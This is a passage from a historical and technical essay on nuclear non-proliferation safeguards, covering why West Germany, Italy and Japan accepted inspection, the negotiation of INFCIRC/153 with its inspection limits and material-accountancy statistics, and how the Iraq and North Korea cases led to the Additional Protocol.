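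West Germany's and Japan's neighbours wanted assurance that neither country would build nuclear weapons. Timerbaev writes that Moscow counted on Belgium, the Netherlands and France to favour control over West German nuclear activity, because they did not want a German bomb either. In 1968 Soviet officials told the Japanese that a nuclear-armed Japan would be a serious security concern for the Soviet Union.

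West Germany's dependence on American nuclear fuel also gave the United States some leverage, but there is little sign that this decided whether West Germany accepted inspection. Timerbaev reports that early in 1967 the United States claimed to have stopped a shipment without which West German nuclear plants would have had to close. The Euratom governments took this badly, and West German resistance to the safeguards article lasted until the end of the year. Article IV's promise of technology was also a weak incentive, because a country could stay out of the treaty and still buy reactors from suppliers that required safeguards only on what they sold.

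Pressure from allies did more. In January 1968 Kiesinger told his defence advisers that he saw serious problems with the draft but that West Germany should be a "good ally" and not stand in the way. His finance minister, Franz-Josef Strauss, firmly opposed the treaty, and Kiesinger needed Strauss's party in his coalition. To ease West German security fears, the Americans promised that the treaty would not affect NATO's joint nuclear planning. The West Germans also worried that NATO might lapse before the treaty did, so Johnson reaffirmed America's defence commitments at the signing ceremony on 1 July 1968. Rusk told Strauss that month that if West Germany did not sign, Western governments as well as the Soviet Union would suspect its intentions. West Germany still did not sign until Brandt became chancellor in 1969.

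Italy's parliament backed the treaty by a large majority in July 1968, but some officials in Rome complained that giving up nuclear weapons meant permanent second-class status. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the following month made the decision on the treaty harder in Rome and Bonn. Japan's ambassador said the American security guarantee made a Japanese bomb unnecessary, and Japan's government told the Soviets that signing was only a matter of timing.

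The guarantee explains why these governments could do without nuclear weapons, but not why they let inspectors into their factories. On inspection, their industrial worries mattered more. Before one round of talks with the allies, Fisher told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that some of the remaining problems concerned NATO's security arrangements, but more concerned national competition in peaceful nuclear energy. Competitors might learn from inspectors how a plant worked, or gain simply because inspection slowed a rival's work and raised a rival's costs.

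West Germany got a good deal of what it wanted on this point. The treaty's preamble supports the use of "instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points", which is close to the West German position of February 1967. Paragraph 3 of Article III protects industry, and paragraph 1 applies safeguards to material rather than to plants as such. When the West German defence minister raised his government's remaining problems in July 1968, Johnson said, apparently joking, that he thought the Germans had practically written the treaty.

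All three countries wanted reciprocity, but none of them got much. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed in 1967 that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons unless the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protecting non-nuclear states against nuclear attack. An American negotiator suspected that the proposal was meant to replace the treaty. Japan declined to co-sponsor the UN resolution commending the treaty, partly because its government did not want to appear to have given up on improving the text, including the rule that only non-nuclear states had to accept safeguards. The voluntary offers partly addressed this complaint and required little of the nuclear powers.

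The dates help to separate these motives. Italy and West Germany signed in 1969 and Japan in early 1970, before anyone knew how the inspections would work. The IAEA's Board settled the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. Italy and West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Signing committed them to little, so all three could wait to read the rules before ratifying, which would bring in the inspectors. If US pressure had been enough, they would have had no reason to wait so long.

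But the inspection rules had been available for four or five years when these countries ratified, so they can't have been the only cause of the delay. The Euratom countries had to negotiate their joint agreement with the IAEA, and Italy ratified only when the other members did. India's nuclear test of 1974 and the treaty's first review conference in 1975 may also have prompted governments to act. The dates are good evidence that the terms of inspection were a condition of joining, but weaker evidence of when or why each government decided to ratify.

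CSSS describes the 1971 rules as a compromise between industrial states that wanted as little interference as possible and states that wanted early warning of diversion. Ozga (2001) is more critical in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis on the history of safeguards. She argues that governments knowingly weakened the system to protect their sovereignty, because they thought imperfect control was better than none. Both accounts fit the behaviour of West Germany and Japan, which accepted a binding duty in return for a say in what the inspectors could do.

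### The charge of discrimination

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so a country that tested later could not gain that status and its exemption from compulsory inspection. India objected to this more strongly than anyone. In April 1968 Vikram Sarabhai, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, told an American official that to support the treaty he would need the nuclear powers to freeze their arsenals and give stronger guarantees, covering nuclear threats against countries without the bomb. He also wanted a single rule on peaceful nuclear explosives, under which either "all nations should be permitted" to make them or none should.

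Sarabhai opposed an Indian explosives programme, so his demand for equal treatment was not just a pretext for building a bomb. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, was concerned about security. In December 1967 Canada's high commissioner in New Delhi warned her that the Canadian parliament would probably demand a review of economic aid and nuclear cooperation if India refused to sign. She replied that with China at India's back and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons. Her foreign secretary said that India would not give up "an iota" of its independence by signing.

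The Americans had a strong argument against letting every state build peaceful explosives. A device for digging a harbour uses the same technology as a weapon, so allowing them would have defeated the purpose of the treaty. They made the same argument to Brazil, which also refused to sign. Article V instead offered states the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. India proved the Americans right in 1974, when it exploded a device it described as peaceful, using material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

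Their answer on disarmament was weaker. When Mexico asked for negotiations on halting the manufacture and improvement of nuclear weapons, State Department officials objected that verifying a halt would mean standing guard over every weapon. The objection was fair, but it did not explain why Article VI could have no timetable. CSSS notes that the number of strategic warheads on each side kept rising until the early 1990s. Foster told the Brazilians that the United States did not enjoy possessing nuclear weapons and had been "saddled" with them, which probably did little to reassure a country he was asking to renounce them.

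In June 1968 the Security Council adopted a resolution committing its nuclear-armed members to act at once if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. Each of those members could veto such action, and some governments thought the resolution only repeated the UN Charter. The superpowers also failed to agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The Soviet Union rejected the American wording because it would have protected West Germany, which had American warheads on its soil.

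The treaty is discriminatory, and its defenders can only argue that the alternative was worse. Inspecting everyone equally would have required the nuclear powers to disarm first or to let inspectors into their weapons plants, and neither superpower would have agreed to either in 1968. For a country with no plans for a bomb, an unequal treaty that restrained its neighbours could be better than no treaty. India could not count on that benefit, because China would keep its weapons and India had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it.

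Pakistan's government made it known that it would not sign unless India did. Israel voted for the UN resolution commending the treaty but then declined to sign it. Its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told the State Department that it would be a mistake to make clear to the Arab states that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat, because their uncertainty would help Israel in peace negotiations. India, Pakistan and Israel all went on to build nuclear weapons.

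The three states that stayed out objected mainly to promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, rather than to the inspections that would have checked that promise, although India had fought hard against inspectors in 1956. Each had enemies nearby and no reliable nuclear guarantee from an ally, and Canada's threat to cut aid did not outweigh that. Resentment of the treaty's inequality does not explain their refusal, since Italy and Japan made the same complaint and joined. Australia came close to staying out too. Its prime minister, John Gorton, told Rusk in 1968 that Australia could not rely on American nuclear weapons, and it ratified only in 1973, after the Labor Party, which was less afraid of attack, had come to power.

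Inspection was therefore compulsory only for governments that had chosen to renounce nuclear weapons, which limits how far the treaty can be credited for the small number of nuclear-armed states. The National Security Archive contrasts the 15 potential nuclear powers of the mid-1960s with the five countries that went on to build weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard think many more countries would have built weapons without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to domestic politics, especially leaders' concern for their own political survival. In her account, many of the governments that accepted inspectors would have stayed non-nuclear anyway.

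### Why safety was not part of the exchange

The treaty does not require anyone to run a reactor safely, and it keeps safety out of the inspectors' work. The IAEA Statute used the word "safeguards" for both safety measures and checks against military use, so a treaty that told states to accept safeguards under the Statute might have brought in the safety powers as well. The "exclusive purpose" clause in Article III prevents this by limiting safeguards to checking that states keep their promise not to make bombs, which has nothing to do with a reactor's cooling system. The drafters were probably more concerned about industrial states' fear of wide-ranging inspections than about safety, which the IAEA's Board had already separated from safeguards in its own rules.

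Nobody seems to have argued for including safety in the treaty. The disputes that the National Security Archive lists concern safeguards, sovereignty, alliances, security guarantees and disarmament, not reactor accidents. The superpowers wanted the treaty because a West German or Indian bomb would threaten them or start a war that drew them in. In 1968, eighteen years before Chernobyl, an accident at a West German reactor seemed likely to harm mainly West Germans. The negotiators were also struggling to get safeguards inspectors into West Germany. Safety inspectors, with the power to question how a plant was designed and run, would have aggravated the fears about industrial secrets that the negotiators were trying to calm.

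Suppliers could in principle have applied the approach of Article III, paragraph 2 to safety as well, by refusing to sell reactors without safety inspection. But they were competing for orders, and they had already made the agency's safeguards part of the reactor trade without including its safety standards.

Reciprocity would have been even harder. The nuclear powers could argue that they should be exempt from safeguards because they already had the weapons the inspectors were looking for. That argument did not apply to safety, since an American or Soviet reactor could melt down like any other. A safety article would therefore have had to bind everyone, but in 1966 the Soviet Union was willing to discuss compulsory inspection only if the inspectors stayed out of its own territory.

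## How INFCIRC/153 made inspection intrusive and limited it

The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970. Article III obliged non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection but did not settle how often inspectors could come, which rooms they could enter or what they could ask to see. The agency's existing rules, INFCIRC/66, were little help because they dealt with single plants and shipments, while the treaty covered a country's whole civil nuclear industry.

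A month later the Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to work out what the agreements should contain. According to Vestergaard (2016), in *The History of the Starting Point*, about 50 states took part in its 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. The Board approved the committee's text in April 1971. The text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), is usually called by its circular number, INFCIRC/153.

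### Eighty-two sessions in Vienna

The governments negotiating INFCIRC/153 started far apart. Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalls in *Safeguards* that states with little nuclear industry wanted to finish quickly, and some would have kept the existing rules. Governments with large industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory safeguards agreement, and those outside Euratom insisted on the same treatment as its members. Other governments had not signed and mainly wanted to avoid paying. The agency's bulletin printed Ungerer's account beside those of Japanese, Soviet, British and American negotiators.

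The committee took no votes. The IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971) reports that the committee reached a consensus on every difficult point. The British delegate, Peter Kelly, remembered that delegates settled many of their arguments in the lounge and in nearby restaurants. Working by consensus helped the industrial states because they could block a text they disliked. A text without their agreement would have been of little use, since their plants most needed inspecting.

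Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wrote that delegates sometimes understood the text they had agreed on differently. He also thought that the paragraphs on how often inspectors could come might have turned out differently with more time. The committee left much of the detail to "subsidiary arrangements", in which the agency and each state specify how the general rules apply to particular plants. The two sides are supposed to complete these within 90 days after the main agreement enters into force.

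INFCIRC/153 is a guide for the Director General in negotiations, and most of its paragraphs set out what "the Agreement should provide". A state is bound only when it concludes its own agreement. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), Iran undertakes to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, in almost the same words as paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153, and the articles keep the same numbering.

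The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) reports that the region's agreements under the treaty differed only on finance, legal immunities, earlier agreements and entry into force. Inspectors therefore had the same powers in Jordan as in Iran.

### What the industrial states won

Industrial states feared for their trade secrets, and paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect them. Inspectors may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it for safeguards work and, as far as necessary, with the Board. Paragraph 8 restricts the agency to the minimum information it needs. A government can keep a drawing it considers especially sensitive and let the agency study it on site. It can also ask the agency to draw an accounting boundary around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without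 seeing the step itself.

A government can refuse a particular inspector. The IAEA Bulletin describes this as entirely a matter for the state, which can also withdraw its acceptance at any time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board.

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points". These are places where they can most easily measure, contain or watch the material, and together they provide all the information that safeguards need. Ungerer says the state and the agency define these points jointly, while Myron Kratzer, who negotiated for the US Atomic Energy Commission, says the agency selects them. The text gives some support to both descriptions, because the agency picks the points when it examines the plant's design but has to write them into the subsidiary arrangements, which need the state's agreement.

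Under paragraph 7, each government must also run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency checks that system's findings. Kratzer explained that if the agency had kept the accounts itself, it would have needed far more staff than it had and would have interfered more in the plants. The arrangement also helped settle the quarrel over Euratom, because every state would have a national or regional control system and the agency would verify all of them. Ungerer thought this would prevent large differences between Euratom's members and other states.

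Under this arrangement, a government planning to divert plutonium would write the accounts that the inspectors read. Paragraph 7 therefore also requires the agency to make independent measurements and observations. Kratzer considered this the essential principle, because a finding that nothing had gone missing had to rest on objective evidence rather than the inspected state's word.

American planners in the 1940s had wanted much stronger controls. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, which Ozga says influenced later thinking about control, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The planners had rejected leaving nuclear industry in national hands and sending inspectors as too weak, so by their standard INFCIRC/153 was a retreat. But the negotiations on the Baruch Plan had failed, and Kelly called the 1971 text a more ambitious code of control than any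 that nations had agreed before.

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 also do not apply to uranium in mines or ore-processing plants. If a state asks, the agency must exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined across the whole country, counting the uranium at a reduced weight. The state can also have up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium exempted, which is the amount the agency now regards as a significant quantity.

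Paragraph 14 allows a state to take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fueling ships. The state must tell the agency how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons with it. The agency has no right to approve the military work or to learn its secrets. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

### Declaring, recording and reporting

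A state's first report to the agency lists all its nuclear material and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement comes into force. The agency uses the report to draw up a single inventory for the country, whatever the origin of the material.

The state also provides design information about each plant, covering its purpose and capacity, where the material is, how it moves, and how the operator measures it. The agency uses this information to divide the plant into material balance areas. An area might be a storeroom, a production line or a whole reactor, provided that the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves it and take stock of what remains. Inspectors may visit the plant to confirm that it matches the description.

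For each area, the operator keeps accounting records of the amount of material and every change in it, and operating records of how it arrived at those figures, including the calibration of tanks and instruments. The operator must keep both sets of records for at least five years, and its measurements must meet the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. The state uses the records to report changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred.

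From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring, or estimating from measurements, everything in the area. The accountants compare the result with what the books say should be there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a fuel plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, its books show 250 kg. If the operator then measures 248.5 kg, the material unaccounted for is 1.5 kg.

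A gap like this can arise without theft, because powder sticks to pipes and filters, and scales and chemical tests are never exact. The IAEA Bulletin notes that some unexplained losses or gains are bound to occur whenever material passes through a series of processes. The figure can be negative, when the plant seems to hold more than it should. Paragraph 30 therefore makes the agency's technical conclusion a statement of how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, with the limits of accuracy.

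Written reports arrive too slowly to give warning by themselves. If plutonium leaves an area on 1 May, the state has until 30 June to report it, and by then a fully prepared state could have made it into weapon parts. The state must send a special report without delay if it has reason to think that losses of material have exceeded an agreed limit, or if a change in the containment has made unauthorised removal possible. But a government that is diverting material is unlikely to send one, so inspectors have to visit.

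### Three kinds of inspection

Before the agency and the state have agreed on the strategic points, the agency uses ad hoc inspections to check the state's first report and any changes since. Inspectors may go wherever the report or their own visits show there is nuclear material. They may also check material before it leaves the country or after it arrives.

Routine inspections begin once the subsidiary arrangements are in place. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, check the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material, and look into the possible causes of any discrepancy. They can make their own measurements, watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicate samples and test the instruments. They may use their own equipment, but they may not operate the plant or direct its staff, and must ask the operator to carry out any operation they need.

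The state gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week's notice in most other cases. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. Even then, it must consider the plant's operating programme and, where practicable, tell the state roughly when to expect inspectors.

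The agency can ask for a special inspection if it thinks that its information, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for it to do its job. Inspectors can then go beyond the strategic points, but the agency must first consult the state and obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, they can take the dispute to the Board or to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The Board can also end the dispute early if it decides that the matter is urgent. The special inspection is therefore the most intrusive power in the text and the one that depends most on the state's cooperation at the time.

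### A ceiling on inspectors' time

Many members of the committee wanted a firmer limit on routine inspections than the old rules provided, and they wrote one into paragraph 80. The limit depends on a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the mass in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms.

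A plant gets at most one routine inspection a year if neither its stock nor its yearly throughput exceeds five effective kilograms. The limit for larger plants is in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a person-year.

- For a reactor or a sealed store, the ceiling is one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 days.
- For other plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, it is 30 × √E days, and never less than 450. E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger.
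- For all other plants, it is 100 days plus 0.4 × E.

A plant that holds 400 kg of plutonium and processes no more than that in a year has an E of 400, because plutonium counts at its full weight. Its inspection allowance is 30 times the square root of 400, or 600 person-days a year. Two inspectors could each spend 300 days there. But a person-day covers only eight hours, so keeping one inspector present around the clock would use up the allowance in 200 days.

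Because the formula uses a square root, the ceiling on inspection days rises more slowly than the amount of plutonium, and four times as much plutonium only doubles it. A plant that processes 8 tonnes a year has a ceiling of about 2,680 days, roughly four and a half times the ceiling for a plant that processes 400 kilograms. A factory that makes 400 tonnes of reactor fuel a year at 4 per cent enrichment has a ceiling of 356 days. Its ceiling is lower, although it handles far more material, because a state would have to enrich the uranium much further to use it in a weapon.

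These figures are ceilings, and the agency must keep inspections to the minimum needed to carry out the procedures. It sets the actual number based on the type of material, how well the state keeps its accounts, and how independent the state's accountants are of the plant's operators. Kratzer added that the agency could pool the allowance for all the facilities of one class in a country. With five reactors, it would have 250 days to divide among them, although the state could object if inspectors concentrated unduly on one.

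### How much material, and how soon

Paragraph 28 states the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. It does not specify how much material is significant or how soon detection must come to be timely. An advisory group of technical experts worked on these questions for several years and gave the agency figures for both in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group offered the figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and that the agency accepted them on that basis.

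The IAEA's glossary lists the current significant quantities and conversion times, and Cochran quotes the detection goals from an earlier edition. The goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a country is free of undeclared material and activities. Where it has reached that conclusion, it may allow itself more time for detection.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
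|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

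The agency watches for two ways of diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes it all at once, so inspectors have to come often enough to notice within the detection goal. In a protracted diversion, the state takes a little at a time between two physical inventories, so the agency relies more on the material balance at the end of that period.

Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that both sets of numbers are too lax. A state that took plutonium metal could have weapon parts ready in ten days, while inspectors could take up to a month to detect the theft and still meet their goal. Even if inspectors found out immediately, the Board and the Security Council would hardly have time to act. Cochran thinks the conversion estimate is about right, since American engineers in 1945 took nine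 days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb.

His case for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight is weaker. His group estimates that a highly skilled designer could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium. But the same estimates give 6 kg for a low-skilled designer who wants a yield of 20 kilotons, similar to the bombs of 1945. With some allowance for material lost in processing, that is not far from the agency's figure of 8 kg. The agency's figure is therefore reasonable for a beginner's first bomb, although a state with experienced designers would need much less.

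### What a balance can miss

These goals are harder to meet at larger plants. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium, since Cochran puts the plutonium in such fuel at around 1 per cent. Measurement error is given as a standard deviation, which describes how widely results scatter around the true value. If the operator draws up one material balance a year and the error is 1 per cent of throughput, it comes to 80 kg.

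Even if nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will rarely be exactly zero. It will follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kg, so about a third of the time it will be more than 80 kg above or below. Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg.

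If the state takes 132 kg, measurement errors are as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it, so the inspectors have only an even chance of raising the alarm. For a 95 per cent chance, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The two margins add up to about 3.3 standard deviations of 80 kg each, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg.

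Smaller losses are much harder to detect. If the state took 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure, the alarm would sound about one time in four. If it took 8 kg, the alarm would sound about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. The operator would have to cut the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent for the balance to show a loss of 8 kg reliably.

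Cochran reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler method. He estimates that the usual accounting difference at a reprocessing plant is 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput and asks how much material a state could hide within it. At a pilot plant that handled 80 tonnes of fuel a year, a state could hide half to one significant quantity in a year, and at a plant ten times larger it could hide one in about a month. He concludes that non-nuclear-weapon states should not have plants of either size.

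His figure is the size of a typical gap, which is not quite a standard deviation, but the lesson is similar. Better instruments reduce the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in proportion to the measurement error. With an error of 0.5 per cent, that loss would fall to 132 kg, still more than 16 significant quantities.

More frequent balances also help. A month's throughput at the large plant is about 670 kg, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, so a monthly balance could reliably reveal a sudden loss of about 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. But the operator would have to measure everything in the plant twelve times a year, and paragraph 4 requires the agency to avoid undue interference in the plant's operation. Also, if a scale always reads slightly wrong in the same direction, the monthly errors add up, and a state that took a little every month might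 go undetected.

These calculations apply to plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid or powder. At most reactors, the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, but they also have to check that the assemblies in the pond are genuine.

### Seals, cameras and design checks

Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure of "fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance to complement it. Containment means the walls, tanks and containers that hold the material, which inspectors seal to reveal any tampering. The agency's 1989 study on the Middle East lists the means of surveillance as human observers, optical devices, and monitors for movement, radiation and reactor power.

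Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container of plutonium, they can check the seal on the next visit and reuse the earlier measurement. The container then adds no new error to the material balance. The plutonium in spent fuel is hard to measure, but the fuel is so bulky and radioactive that it is difficult to remove unnoticed. A camera over a reactor's storage pond can show whether anyone moved a heavy transport cask between visits.

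The IAEA's glossary lists the main ways a government can cheat. It can falsify records or replace real fuel with dummies, but independent measurements can catch both. It can borrow material from another plant to fill a gap while inspectors are present, though seals at the other plant make this harder. It can also keep its thefts within the measurement error, so that the books balance as well as they normally do. Rechecking the books will not expose such a theft, but a camera or radiation monitor at the exit might.

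Checking a plant's design protects its material accounts. If the plant has a pipe or door that the drawings don't show, someone could take plutonium out without passing a measuring point, and the balance would be wrong however good the instruments were. Inspectors may notice such a route when they compare the plant with its drawings. They can also look for changes that would let the plant make something the state has not declared.

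Cameras and seals do not remove the uncertainty in a material balance. A camera shows that something moved but not necessarily what it contained, and a broken seal goes unnoticed until somebody examines it. The agency may also need the state's consent to use these devices, since paragraph 75 allows it to apply seals or install its own equipment only if the subsidiary arrangements provide for it. Kratzer admitted in 1971 that no safeguards system offered complete assurance of detecting a diversion.

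Commercial secrecy can limit these checks, as it did at enrichment plants. The owners of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, did not want inspectors to study their valuable technology. In the early 1980s Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a method that combined routine checks on the uranium with visits to the centrifuge halls. The visits had an element of surprise, to deter operators from making highly enriched uranium between routine inspections, and the rules protected the owners' designs.

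According to the analyst Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, the agency still could not verify how much a centrifuge plant could produce. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors had left, so they would miss it even if they had entered the right rooms.

### When the agency cannot be sure

The agency tells the state what it found in each material balance area and asks for more information if something remains unexplained. A corrected record or a second measurement should resolve most discrepancies. If a discrepancy remains, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which has two powers under INFCIRC/153.

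Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, such as letting inspectors into a building, it can call on the state to act at once. The state cannot delay this by starting a dispute procedure.

Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It may report the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly and, where applicable, impose the other penalties in the Statute. The state can't take such a finding to arbitration. A government that keeps inspectors out or loses its records can therefore be reported to the Security Council without proof that it diverted nuclear material.

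Read literally, paragraph 19 could apply to an honest operator of a large plant, since accounting alone cannot rule out that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from 8 tonnes. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance all the safeguards measures have provided, including seals and cameras, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The paragraph also says that the Board "may" report the state, so the Board can decide that a gap in the accounts does not indicate diversion. Judging the evidence is a political task, and the committee gave it to the governments on the Board rather than to the inspectors.

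This helps explain how states could accept a binding duty that rested on imprecise measurement. A gap in the accounts obliged the state to answer questions but did not count as a breach, and the state knew in advance who could ask the questions, where they could go and how long they could stay. If the rules had treated every missing kilogram as a violation, the operators of large plants would have been in constant breach, and their governments would probably have refused to ratify.

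West Germany, Italy and Japan spent ten months in Vienna bargaining over inspectors' days and access to their plants. All three then ratified the treaty and accepted a duty to account for all their plutonium. Experts had not yet put numbers on the agency's goals, so there was no agreed figure for how much plutonium could go missing before it mattered.

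## Where the safeguards obligation runs out

INFCIRC/153 set out in detail how inspectors should check the nuclear material a government had declared, but gave them few ways to find material it had hidden. Iraq, whose agreement came into force in 1972, ran a secret weapons programme for years without the inspectors noticing. The IAEA discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much wider powers to search the country.

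### Iraq's uninspected buildings

Before the war, inspectors visited three declared facilities at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. Iraq had also declared the large amounts of uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and it did not misuse them. But in other buildings at Al Tuwaitha, some next to the inspected ones, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated and testing machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Larger plants for enriching uranium and making weapons were operating or under construction elsewhere in the country.

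*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two American government laboratories, explains how the rules helped Iraq hide all this. On routine visits, inspectors could enter only the agreed points in declared facilities, so they could not go into the building next door. Iraq made more than 100 tons of its own uranium concentrate and fed it to a secret conversion plant. It did not have to report the concentrate, because the full accounting rules began only when uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Nor did it have to report the workshops that made magnets and centrifuge parts, because they held no nuclear material, and foreign suppliers had no duty to tell the agency what they had sold. Iraq could build an entire enrichment plant without breaking the rules, because it had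 to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Iraq had promised to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and it broke that agreement by concealing some. But the procedures for checking compliance mostly covered what the state had declared. Safeguards officials call a declaration "correct" if everything in it is accounted for, and "complete" if it leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the agency checked almost exclusively for correctness.

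Other governments had some of the missing information. In the year before the war they were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment but did not give the agency evidence of this. At least one government already suspected Al Tarmiya, the site of an enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have been enough, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

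### North Korea and the special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but missed the treaty's deadline for a safeguards agreement and had none in force until April 1992. It then declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a large reprocessing plant, which it called a "radiochemical laboratory". It said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one run, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

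Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, and analysis of the samples indicated that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. American officials suspected that it had removed as much as a full reactor core in 1989, which could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. They gave the agency satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores of radioactive waste. By analysing the waste, inspectors could have worked out how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the agency's staff showed the images to the Board, its members were "stunned to silence", because the agency had previously avoided using outside intelligence.

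North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military and had nothing to do with reprocessing. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected this too, the Board used paragraph 18 for the first time and demanded access without delay. North Korea refused again and gave notice in March that it would leave the treaty. The Board then found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

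The Council called on North Korea to comply but did not force it to. The United States negotiated with it directly, and in June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plants at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. The agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and that one more day's notice was enough, since it had already given the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

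Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency did its part by detecting, investigating and reporting the breach. They add that this was probably easier because the suspect activities took place at or beside the declared plants. The inspectors found the problem within months, and governments then had fourteen years to act before the first test.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The agency could use its existing powers to make some of the changes that Iraq had shown to be necessary. In 1992 the Board changed the rules so that states would describe new plants earlier, and in 1995 it accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. Other changes needed new legal authority. Between July 1996 and April 1997, a committee open to all member states negotiated a model agreement to supplement a state's safeguards agreement. The Board approved it that May as the Additional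 Protocol, or INFCIRC/540.

Under the protocol, a state has to declare its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. It must describe the buildings on each nuclear site, its plans for the industry, and its manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Iraq would have had to declare its workshops or lie about them, and its suppliers' export reports might have exposed the lie.

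"Complementary access" also lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site. If the agency has a question about the declaration or finds an inconsistency in it, it can ask to visit other places. The usual notice is 24 hours, but it can be as short as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors walk, provided they can still settle the question they came to resolve.

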